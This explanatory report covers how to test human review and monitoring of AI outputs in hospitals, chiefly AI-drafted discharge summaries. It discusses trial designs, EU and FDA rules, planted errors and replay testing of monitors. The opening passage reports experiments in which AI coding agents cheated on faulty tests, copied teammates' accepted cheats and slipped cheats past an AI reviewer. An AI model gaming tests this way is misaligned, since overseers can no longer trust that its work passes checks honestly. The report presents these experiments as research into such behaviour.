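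When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an escape rate of 0.6%, which is excellent by the usual measure. The rejected code stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there then cheated.

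An escape rate counts an output as harmless once a checker has rejected it, which is less reasonable if other systems can still read the output than if it disappears. For example, a doctor might reject the mistaken ibuprofen advice, but the drafting tool could keep that draft in its history and use it when writing the next reply.

Vaid's results suggest that warnings and fresh starts can reduce cheating. In one experiment, a message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an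 empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. In simulated networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

Unlike the evidence from software and law, these experiments randomly varied the label a check gave each output, so they can show that the label changed what agents did next. But they are simulations of cheating, which differs from honest error. The cheat let agents pass a test that correct code would fail. A wrong dose or an invented court case offers no such advantage, so agents might copy it less often. They might also copy it more often, because all the agents in the experiments were told that cheating was forbidden,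 while an honest mistake comes with no warning until someone notices it.

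## Why are multi-site evaluations of safeguards rare?

Vaid could run 17 experiments because the workers, the tasks and the reviewer were all software. An equivalent experiment with people would assign several hospitals or companies different ways of checking AI outputs and count the errors that got through. The July 2026 review of clinical AI found no such trial. Penda Health's trial came closest, but its 16 clinics belong to one organisation, and the researchers randomised access to the tool, not how officers checked its outputs.

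### Barriers that practitioners report

Rao and colleagues give the broadest account of the obstacles. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops for AI developers, organisations that use AI, outside evaluators, academics and US federal agencies. They combined the participants' comments with 87 papers and sorted the obstacles common to all kinds of monitoring into five groups: trusted methods, visibility, pace of change, incentives and resources. Their findings show which obstacles practitioners face, but not how often each has prevented a study. These obstacles concern monitoring in general, but a study across several sites is likely to face most of them more than once.

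Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. One complained that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Hospitals in a joint study would first have to agree on a measure, because the same data could show a model succeeding on one measure and failing on another. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It did well on the usual score, which reflects how well a model ranks patients by risk, but when an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were right, it learned that most were wrong.

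Multi-site evaluations are difficult partly because no single party sees the whole system. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can see little of the models themselves. Privacy law and promises to business customers can both stop a company from sharing activity logs without consent. Some staff also use AI through personal accounts. If staff in a study's comparison group did this, the researchers might never know, and the two groups would look more alike than they should.

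Agreed methods go out of date because generative AI changes quickly. Participants struggled to work out how to monitor new features before vendors released more, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

Incentives often work against evaluation too. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies have little reason to report incidents that could expose them to lawsuits. Even willing organisations may be slow to agree to a study. One participant said that approving a field study can take months, even when it is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Adding sites makes delays more likely. If each of six hospitals has an even chance of approving a study within three months, and they decide independently, the chance that all six will do so is under 2%.

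According to IHI, most health systems have neither the staff nor the funding for comprehensive monitoring, and they rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. This may be why so many of the published accounts come from places like Stanford and Duke, which have their own data science teams. A multi-site study that recruited only such hospitals would provide little evidence about other hospitals.

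Rao and colleagues also list gaps in what they call human factors monitoring, which measures how people and AI systems interact. Organisations know too little about who uses a system, what for, and how users' behaviour changes as they get used to it. They also make too little use of the usage data they already collect. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the published material, which Rao and colleagues say may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

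Asking users for feedback is a poor substitute for evaluation. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. At Penda, nearly all the ratings were positive, so feedback can be biased either way. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies, which observe AI in actual use, but these don't necessarily compare different ways of checking.

### Why safeguards are harder to test than tools

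A trial of a tool can compare patients whose doctors have it with patients whose doctors don't, but to test a safeguard, researchers also need to know which outputs were wrong. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that after predictive AI is launched, the correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Generative AI makes this harder because an expert often has to judge the output. Doctors usually find out whether a patient develops sepsis, but no later event reliably shows that a drafted reply left out a warning.

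The evaluation of Hyperscribe gives an idea of how much clinician time a multi-site evaluation would take. Clinicians spent 919 hours on 823 cases, or about 67 minutes each. At that pace, judging 500 outputs from each of ten hospitals would take nearly 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Judging a short reply should be quicker than writing detailed scoring criteria, as those clinicians did, but in a careful study a second reviewer would also judge each case.

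The choice of judges also matters. If each hospital used its own experts, a difference between hospitals might only mean that some experts were stricter. Differing standards probably help explain why Penda's two audits disagreed so sharply about harmful advice. A central panel would apply one standard everywhere, but the hospitals would have to send it patients' records, which would be subject to the same legal limits on sharing data.

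Serious harm is rare, so a single site sees too few cases to compare two ways of checking. Existing national incident reporting systems are a poor way to pool cases across sites. The Department of Veterans Affairs' system had no category for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a 2025 study, examined the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading.

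The system under test may also change during the study. Many products rely on another company's model, which that company may update after the product's release, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out. Suppose four hospitals add a second check and four do not. If the first four receive an update in March and the others in June, then for three months the groups will differ in both the model and the check. The researchers could ask the vendor to freeze the version, but then some patients would get an older and perhaps less accurate model.

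Researchers need the original draft and the final reply to calculate a catch rate, and they also need the information the model received to explain a miss. The vendor may hold some of this and the hospital the rest. Even the vendor may not have everything. In 2024, an advisory committee to the FDA recognised that device makers could struggle to supply details, such as stress test results, when they build on another company's model.

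Sites also record overrides differently. The Dutch study of draft replies showed that two hospitals whose doctors behaved identically could report override rates of 42% and 75% if they defined an override differently. Penda tracks visits that end with a red alert, while Stanford asks clinicians whether they agree with an output, and one measure cannot be converted into the other.

Perhaps the hardest obstacle to overcome is that organisations treat human review as a condition of using the tool, so nobody assigns some sites to a different form of review. A hospital that removed the review at some sites could expose patients to unchecked errors. In the US, it might also change the tool's legal status, since summarising software is regulated more lightly only if a person can verify its output.

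That is a good reason not to have a group with no review, but a study could still compare two kinds of review. Half the sites could ask doctors to decide on their own answer before opening the draft, while the other half let them read the draft first. A doctor would still check every reply. The reluctance may have more to do with what the study might find. A hospital that has assured patients that a doctor checks every draft has little to gain from a study showing that the doctors miss half the errors.

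### What regulators require

Organisations would have a stronger reason to run these studies if regulators demanded evidence that human checks work. So far, neither the European Union nor the FDA has made this a general requirement.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can monitor, override and stop any system it classes as high-risk. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using such a system must ensure that the people overseeing it are competent. Under the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), the system's maker must also monitor it after launch, "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing performance data throughout its life to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act.

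The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The monitoring duty is not explicitly postponed, but it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for deciding which systems are high-risk apply.

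A system already on the market by its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but a system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Makers can then adapt the plan to their own organisation, but outsiders may find it harder to compare results from different makers.

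Some of the tools hospitals use most may never be classed as high-risk. Armoundas and Singh explain that medical software is high-risk when EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Some drafting and summarising tools may not be medical devices, in which case they would usually fall outside this class.

For systems that fall under the Act, these duties concern whether people can oversee the system. A maker has to give a competent person the information and controls to reject a bad output, but doesn't have to show how often people reject bad outputs. It could choose to include that rate in its monitoring data, and a strict authority might ask for it. Neither duty requires comparing one form of oversight with another.

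The US position is less settled. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including how to build in human oversight. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On Real World Performance Of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request set no new expectations. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't either. According to its web page, the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy, and it doesn't set out what evidence makers should submit. By November, the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

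Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A maker would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm that it works under realistic conditions. This confirmation could range from a test on past patient data, through silent deployment, to a randomised study where warranted.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. Options for this monitoring include repeating the benchmarks, checking for performance drift and having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The reviewers could measure the share of errors that users catch only if they also saw what each user did with the output.

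Few AI devices on the market appear to have monitoring plans. Dolin and colleagues, writing in 2025, cite a then recent review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. These tools were almost certainly predictive, because MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The 9% figure covers makers' plans rather than hospitals' own monitoring, so it doesn't conflict with the survey in which more than half of US hospitals monitored AI. Makers that have a plan may also never carry it out.

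### Are large trials too slow?

Large trials are slow, expensive and soon out of date, which is the strongest argument against waiting for them. By the time the results of Penda's trial appeared, newer models had overtaken GPT-4o, and detecting a modest effect would have required more than ten times as many patients. Hospitals that waited for a trial of that size would deny patients any benefit in the meantime, and the results might apply to a product that the vendor had already replaced.

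RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI* describes a more basic objection from Patel and Blumenthal. Nobody could test every possible interaction with a generative tool before approving it, and such tests could not capture everything it does afterwards. They suggest overseeing these tools through a system similar to the training, evaluation and lifelong supervision of clinicians. Hospitals check new doctors' qualifications, watch their work and step in when something goes wrong, without running a randomised trial of each one.

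This argument is convincing against making every tool wait for a large trial, but weaker against testing safeguards. A trial of a safeguard mainly tests people, whose habits change more slowly than models do. Newer models make different mistakes, so a measurement of the share of errors that doctors catch today will go out of date. But if doctors catch more errors when they decide on an answer before reading the model's draft, that result could hold even after the model is replaced several times.

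The comparison with doctors is also limited because one doctor's bad habit mostly affects her own patients, while a faulty update to a shared model can show the same mistake to thousands of doctors on the same day. Patients would then depend on those doctors noticing the mistake, and the missing trials would measure how often they do.

Organisations can answer some questions much faster by randomising within routine use. Penda's rollout of version 2 compared two groups of officers across nearly 40,000 visits in 11 weeks. A hospital could test a safeguard in a similar way by having its software show half of the doctors the patient's medication list beside each draft and the other half only the draft. Reviewers would judge a sample of replies from both groups. The software would assign the groups automatically, so most of the cost would be in the judging, and the hospital could repeat the test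 after a major update.

A quick comparison can replace a large trial for common errors and for details such as screen layout or the wording of a warning. It can't replace one for rare, serious harm, because too few cases would occur. One hospital's result also can't show what would happen in a hospital with different staff, software and workload.

A short test can also mislead when an effect takes time to appear. Penda's rollout showed a clear improvement only after the first month, once the coaching had begun, so a four-week test might have led Penda to conclude that the tool made no difference. A short test can also overstate the benefit of a new warning, which doctors may heed for a month and then learn to ignore.

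Quick tests can also interfere with later research. Penda's rollout may have interfered with its randomised trial, because some officers in the comparison group had probably already used the tool. A hospital that constantly experiments on the same doctors could run out of doctors who haven't been influenced by an earlier version of the check.

These comparisons are quick only if approval is quick too. Several hospitals could agree on one protocol, have it approved once, and run the same short test whenever the model changes. That would give them a multi-site evaluation without a new study each time, provided they agreed beforehand on what counts as an error and kept both the original drafts and the final replies.

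## What should a prospective evaluation compare and count?

Discharge summaries would suit a shared protocol of this kind. A hospital sends one to the patient's family doctor at discharge, who often has to act on it without any other account of the stay. If an AI draft leaves warfarin off the list of medicines and nobody notices, the family doctor may stop prescribing it and the patient may have a stroke. Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service planned a national rollout of a tool that drafts these summaries. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs wanted more evidence of its safety first.

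### One tool, two kinds of review

In the trial, every hospital would use the same drafting tool. Half would keep ordinary review, in which a physician reads, edits and signs the draft. The other half would use structured review, in which each sentence in the draft would link to the note or test result it came from. Before signing, the physician would also have to mark each medicine on a list as continued, changed or stopped. The software would build this list from the hospital's records and from what outside pharmacies had dispensed.

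The links and the list deal with different errors. A link helps a physician check something the draft states, but if the draft omits a medicine, there is no sentence to link. The list would show the warfarin even if the draft didn't mention it.

Developers can already link AI drafts to their sources. Stanford's MedAgentBrief adds citations to its drafts, according to TechTarget, and *LCDS* (2025) describes a system that attributes its summaries to their sources so that experts can review them. In tests, LCDS produced more accurate and more traceable summaries than earlier methods. These results don't show that busy physicians open the links or find more mistakes when they do.

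Structured review has two parts, as does Qazi and colleagues' warning display, and the trial would measure only the combined effect of the review's two parts. That is reasonable if hospitals would adopt both parts anyway.

Other trials of drafting tools compare physicians who have the tool with physicians who don't. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients, some by editing AI drafts and others from scratch. Editing a draft saved about a minute per summary, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. NYU Langone plans a similar comparison in live care, switching its tool on for only some clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

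Such a trial can help a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but it doesn't separate the quality of the drafts from the quality of the checking. Two hospitals could each have serious errors in 6% of finished summaries for different reasons. At one, 6% of the drafts were wrong and the physicians caught nothing. At the other, 15% were wrong and the physicians caught 60% of the errors. A comparison with summaries written by hand would make the two hospitals look the same, although the first has no working safeguard. The Kyoto team kept the unedited drafts as a third group, so each draft can be compared with its reviewed version.

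Physician-written summaries are still a useful benchmark, because physicians make mistakes too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reviewers scored the potential harm of summaries from 100 hospital stays on a scale of 0 to 7. The LLM's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. A hospital would want to know if both kinds of review left more errors than physicians did when writing summaries themselves. It could find out by auditing some summaries from before the tool was introduced, without adding a third group to the trial.

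### Choosing what to randomise

The software could pick the kind of review at random each time a physician opens a draft. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five UK schools in which the platform randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor alone or to a tutor who approved, edited or replaced an AI model's messages before the pupil saw them. With this method, the same people work under both conditions, so differences between individuals largely cancel out.

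But using one kind of review can change how physicians do the other. Suppose physicians catch 50% of errors when they use only ordinary review and 70% when they use only structured review. If the two alternate at random, a physician who has just worked through the structured review's list of medicines may check medicines more carefully in the next draft, even under ordinary review. Her catch rate under ordinary review might rise to 60%, and the measured benefit would be 10 percentage points instead of 20. Or she might come to depend on the list and stop checking medicines when it doesn't appear. If her catch rate under ordinary review fell to 40%, the measured benefit would be 30 points.

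*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows mathematically that randomising decision by decision gives biased results when users become more trusting, tire of alerts or gradually learn when the algorithm is right. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance the paper reviews, only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation.

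Their remedy is to randomise people and stagger the dates. Some physicians would always have structured review, some would never have it, some would start on a random date and others would lose it on a random date. On any given day, researchers could then compare new users with experienced ones. The lasting effect τ is the sum of two parts,

τ = δ + Δ,

where δ is the effect on someone's first use and Δ is the change that comes with habit. If the list raises the catch rate by 20 points at first but physicians later click through it and lose 12 of them, the lasting benefit is 8 points. The physicians who lose the list show whether using it has made them better or worse at checking without it. Wang and Baiocchi's model assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends a single action, which leaves out many LLMs, but they expect the same ideas to apply.

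Randomising individual physicians risks contamination between trial arms, because physicians on the same ward share patients and talk to each other. *Study protocol for a multi-center stepped-wedge cluster randomized trial*, which concerns an app for young people with HIV in Kenya, gives this risk as the reason for not randomising individuals within a clinic. For structured review, randomising whole hospitals is safer.

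Researchers cannot evaluate a monitoring programme by comparing physicians who use the same tool. If a monthly audit leads the quality team to rewrite the tool's instructions, every physician's drafts change, including the comparison group's.

### Four schedules for whole hospitals

The table shows how four hospitals could take part under each design. Each letter stands for two months of ordinary review (O) or structured review (S). A real trial would need more hospitals.

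| Design | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomised | SSSSSS | SSSSSS | OOOOOO | OOOOOO | The two groups of hospitals may differ from the start |
| Cluster-crossover | SSSOOO | SSSOOO | OOOSSS | OOOSSS | Habits from one period carry over into the next |
| Stepped-wedge | OSSSSS | OOSSSS | OOOSSS | OOOOSS | Changes over time can look like an effect |
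| Interrupted time series | OOOSSS | OOOSSS | OOOSSS | OOOSSS | Anything else that changes on the same date can look like an effect |

In a cluster-randomised trial, the hospitals in one group might happen to have better pharmacists. Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting more hospitals and balancing the groups on error rates measured beforehand.

A cluster-crossover trial compares each hospital with itself, so it usually needs fewer hospitals. But physicians at A and B may go on checking medicines carefully after the list disappears. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn may carry over permanently. A drug trial can leave a gap for the first drug to wear off, but a gap wouldn't make physicians forget a habit.

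In a stepped-wedge trial, like the one planned for ClinGuard, hospitals switch to the new safeguard in random order. Hospitals tend to like this design because they all eventually get the safeguard. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* gives this as one reason for using the design in a nationwide Brazilian trial. The design has also worked in a small trial at four stroke centres, where an AI alert combined with a messaging system cut the time to clot removal by 11 minutes among 243 patients (Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*).

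Structured review becomes more common as the year goes on, so if the vendor improves the model in month seven, most of the better drafts will fall in the structured group. Researchers can adjust for trends shared by all the hospitals, but the adjustment works less well if the update helps some hospitals more than others. With a staggered start, the team may also be tempted to improve the safeguard along the way. The Kenyan HIV researchers planned to refine their app using feedback from the first clinics. That is sensible for a service, but in a trial it means the last sites test a different product from the first.

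In an interrupted time series, researchers measure errors for several months, introduce the safeguard, and see whether the trend changes. Poursoltan and colleagues include time-series methods among the options when randomisation isn't possible. If a hospital hires two ward pharmacists in the same month, researchers can't separate the pharmacists' effect on errors from the list's. A comparison hospital that didn't change its review would help.

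For structured review, a cluster-randomised trial that starts with two months of ordinary review at every hospital looks like the best choice. Physicians' habits are likely to carry over, which could bias a crossover trial, and the model may well change during the year, which could bias a stepped-wedge trial. The cluster-randomised design needs more hospitals than either alternative.

### Keeping the hospitals comparable

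Safeguards with the same name can work differently in different hospitals. When the medication list shows warfarin but the physician believes the patient has stopped taking it, one hospital might require a call to the pharmacist while another lets the physician tick a box. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that the rule for settling disagreements between radiologist and AI, not the algorithm, determined how many women were called back for more tests. It therefore recommends that a trial across several regions use the same rule at every site and a single software version, frozen and recorded.

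Freezing the version isn't always possible or right. If the vendor withdraws a model or repairs a dangerous fault, all the hospitals should update on the same day. The software should also record the model version on each draft so researchers can analyse the periods before and after the update separately. The team could run the same set of old cases through the tool every week to detect unannounced updates.

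*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing the rules for updates and rollback in advance, as do Armoundas and Singh. In its example, a new version runs silently for seven days before clinicians see its output. The paper is about predictive models, but these rules suit a drafting tool too.

Contamination probably affected Penda's trial. It can occur even when researchers randomise hospitals, because trainee physicians rotate between them. Researchers should therefore record each physician's earlier experience of structured review and keep hospitals that share trainees in the same group.

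The list may add little in hospitals where a pharmacist already checks every patient's medicines at discharge. The trial should recruit hospitals with and without this check, divide each kind evenly between the groups and report results for each kind separately.

These choices give researchers room to find the answer they hoped for. After seeing the data, they could decide that a missing follow-up appointment isn't a serious error, or leave out the month after an update. They should therefore publish the main outcome, the definition of an error, the sampling method and the planned analysis before the first patient enters the trial, and commit to reporting the result whatever it is.

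### What to count

A discharge summary can contain several errors, so it makes sense to count errors instead of faulty documents. Otherwise, a physician who corrects a dose but doesn't notice that warfarin is missing would count as having caught either everything or nothing.

| Outcome | Definition | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors remaining | Serious errors per 100 signed summaries, whoever made them | Expert audit |
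| Escape rate | AI errors still present in the signed summary, as a share of all AI errors in the drafts | Audit of each draft and its signed version |
| False corrections | Correct statements that the reviewer made wrong, per 100 summaries | Audit of each draft and its signed version |
| Staff time | Minutes spent reviewing, plus any time pharmacists and others spend on questions and corrections | Software logs and direct observation |
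| Later actions | Wrong prescriptions, missed appointments or needless tests that resulted from the summary within 30 days | Records of the patient's own doctor and pharmacy |
| Patient harm | Injuries, readmissions and deaths within 30 days, with a judgement of whether the summary contributed | Hospital records and calls to patients |

The main outcome should be the number of serious errors remaining, because the escape rate could improve even if the summaries do not. Physicians who find the list tedious may ignore the AI draft and write their own summary, which removes the AI's errors but adds some of their own. Physicians in the Stanford pilot often left the AI's text unused. The audit should therefore cover every discharge for which the tool wrote a draft, whether or not the physician used it.

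The software should also log whether physicians do the check. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey published in October 2026, clinicians said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. A physician can mark 15 medicines as "continued" in ten seconds. If structured review made no difference, evaluators could use the log to tell whether physicians had used the list properly and still missed errors, or had clicked through it without checking.

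Researchers need to agree on what counts as an omission, because no summary includes everything. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same patients, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't critical. That is plausible, although physicians can also share a blind spot. A better approach is to list in advance what a safe summary must contain, such as every medication change and every pending test result.

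Auditors could grade each error with the scale from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where physicians scored errors from 0 to 5 by the harm each could cause if uncorrected. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* sorts errors into seven predefined categories, including factual errors, omissions and contradictions, but relies on the treating physician to notice them.

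Errors that get past the safeguards can stay in a medical record for days or years. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about research at AI companies, proposes reporting how long each defect in AI-written work goes undiscovered, grouped by severity. A hospital could do the same, since an error that a pharmacist notices the same afternoon is much less dangerous than one that three later doctors copy.

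Counting harm can conflict with the duty to prevent it. An auditor who finds that a real patient's summary omits warfarin has to tell someone, and the correction may prevent harm the trial would have counted. Auditors should report serious errors immediately and still record them as having escaped review. Since they would correct errors in both groups, the comparison stays fair, but the trial will slightly underestimate how much harm either kind of review allows.

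### Who audits, and which summaries

The auditors must not know which kind of review produced a summary, which is easy to arrange if the software removes the links and tick marks first. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* shows that blind comparison is feasible with real summaries. Eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital assessed 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a physician and the other by an LLM, without knowing which was which.

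This trial needs a list of errors rather than the general scores those clinicians gave. Before seeing any summary, one expert would read the patient's record and list what a safe summary must contain. Another would check the draft and the signed version against that list, in random order and without labels. The same person should check both versions so that a difference in strictness isn't mistaken for a correction. A second auditor should recheck some of the cases, since the raters at Penda often disagreed.

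Choosing which summaries to audit matters as much as choosing the auditors. Reading only those in which the medicines list raised a warning saves time but can be misleading, as the following figures for 1,000 invented summaries show.

| | Summaries | AI errors | Repaired | Escaped | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 100 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Without a warning | 900 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80% |
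| All | 1,000 | 100 | 48 | 52 | 52% |

Auditing only the first row would give an escape rate of 10%, when the true rate is 52%. The team could audit all 100 summaries with a warning and a random 90 of the others, counting each of those 90 ten times. The 90 would contain about six errors, five of them escaped, so the estimate for the whole row would be imprecise, though close to the truth on average. The software should also generate the warnings silently at the hospitals with ordinary review, so that the researchers can sample both groups in the same way.

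### Planting errors in live work

Serious errors may be too rare for an audit to find many of them, so researchers could also plant some.

Airports have for years used software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to some of the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport found 88% of these test images. At many airports, officers who find fewer than a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

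Medicine also has precedents for testing checks with planted errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2001 study that put artificial errors into medication carts and measured how many a second check found. In *Frequentie van en determinanten voor een juiste afhandeling*, researchers sent Dutch hospital pharmacies the records of invented patients, containing 40 prescribing errors. The pharmacies had to handle these patients as if they were real and report the errors they found. Invented patients can't be harmed, but they wouldn't work well for discharge summaries, because physicians know whom they have treated.

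Alternatively, researchers can plant an error in the draft for a real patient and remove it before anyone can use it. A pharmacist would first approve a list of possible changes. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends changing exactly one fact and keeping an otherwise identical version without the error. Researchers can then also count how often physicians wrongly change sound statements in the error-free version. Lavinda scores detection and repair separately because an AI model in one of her tests flagged a wrong unit but still got the corrected calculation wrong.

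Only the physician reviewing the draft should be able to see the version with the planted error. When she signs, the software would hold the summary and alert her to the error, whether or not she had found it. It would release the summary only after confirming that the correct fact had been restored. A pharmacist would check this independently, and the team would first test the mechanism on dummy records. Even with these safeguards, planted errors should concern only facts that nobody will act on before the correction. For example, a physician who reads that warfarin has been stopped might tell the patient so at the bedside before signing.

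Physicians should agree beforehand to receive planted errors at unannounced times. An ethics committee would have to approve the plan, and patients should be able to refuse. If even one planted error reaches a patient, another clinician or the permanent record, the team should stop planting errors at every hospital until it has found and fixed the cause.

Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. Airports use test images partly because officers look harder when threats appear more often, so a high hit rate on test images may not apply to real weapons. Hospitals should keep planted errors infrequent and equally common in both groups. They should also withhold individual results from managers, or physicians will have a reason to look for planted errors.

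Planted errors can also be unrealistic. Officers judged that 34% of the airport's test images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Someone who learns to spot such flaws may score well without looking for weapons. To make planted errors more realistic, hospitals could base them on mistakes the tool has actually made. Because of these risks, planting belongs in a small additional study, after the hospitals have shown they can run the main trial.

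### Testing a monitor on old faults

Researchers can test a monitor without involving patients. They take several months of stored drafts, insert a fault that begins on a known date, such as a data feed that stops including medicines from other hospitals, and run the monitor on the drafts in order. They record whether the monitor raises an alarm and how long it takes. They use months without a fault to measure how often it raises false alarms.

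Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used past incidents to test a monitor that reads an AI system's output for fluent but false content. It caught all six faults that it was designed to recognise and none of four unfamiliar ones. It raised no false alarms on four sound outputs, but a sample this small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 60%. Wu also switched off each detection rule in turn to confirm that the monitor then missed the matching fault. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no trace in text a user would see, so no monitor of this kind could have caught them.

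Before looking at data from a 26-day silent run, Wu wrote down the conditions for going live. The monitor raised no alarms in its first 12 days of live use, so Wu reported its accuracy as undefined instead of treating the lack of alarms as a success.

Detection delay is easier to interpret as a number of patients. If a hospital discharges 40 patients a day and a fault affects 5% of their drafts, a ten-day delay means 20 patients have faulty drafts. An average delay can mislead if it leaves out faults that the monitor never detects, as it does in *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing models that predict clinical risk. By that measure, a monitor that finds only the five most obvious of ten faults, in an average of three days, would look better than one that finds all ten in an average of six. An evaluation therefore has to report the number of missed faults beside the average delay.

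False alarms build up because monitoring is continuous. A monitor that tests 20 measures every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will produce about six false alarms a month. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable monitors that raise repeated false alarms, and so tests detectors over simulated 30-day periods instead of once. Before setting the monitor's threshold, a hospital should decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

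For monitors that rely on an LLM judge, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that clinicians audit random cases and track how often they disagree with the judge. A running total called a CUSUM can show when disagreement has risen. In a simple version,

*S* today = the larger of 0 and (*S* yesterday + *x* − *k*),

where *x* is today's number of disagreements and *k* is slightly more than the usual number. Suppose clinicians usually disagree with the judge once a day, *k* is 2, and the alarm sounds when *S* reaches 3. One day with three disagreements raises *S* to 1, and it returns to 0 the next day. If a fault causes three disagreements every day, the alarm sounds on the third day.

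The audit has to be quick for this to work. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector that received the correct answers a month late never raised an alarm during a test period of about 33 days. The relevant delay runs from the start of the fault to when someone fixes it, including the time auditors spend reading.

Replay can show that a monitor detects a fault, but not that the hospital then does anything useful. To find out whether a monitoring programme reduces errors, researchers would have to randomly assign some hospitals to use it and others not to.

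### From replay to many hospitals

The order of the work matters because each step can reveal a problem that would ruin the next one or put patients at risk.

| Step | What happens | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The team runs the medicines check and the monitor on old cases with known faults | Both catch the faults they were built to catch, within the limits set beforehand for delay and false alarms |
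| Silent deployment | The tool drafts a summary for every discharge, but no physician sees it | The drafts are accurate enough to show to physicians, and auditors agree on what counts as a serious error |
| One hospital | Physicians use structured review with real patients | They really do the check, the time it takes is acceptable, and the system stores both the draft and the signed version |
| Several hospitals | Researchers randomise hospitals to ordinary or structured review | Before wider use: fewer serious errors remain, and any extra staff time is worth it |

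Moving beyond the single hospital does not require evidence of fewer errors. One hospital will usually have too few serious errors to show whether they have become less common, and teams that continued only after a good result would sometimes be acting on a chance result.

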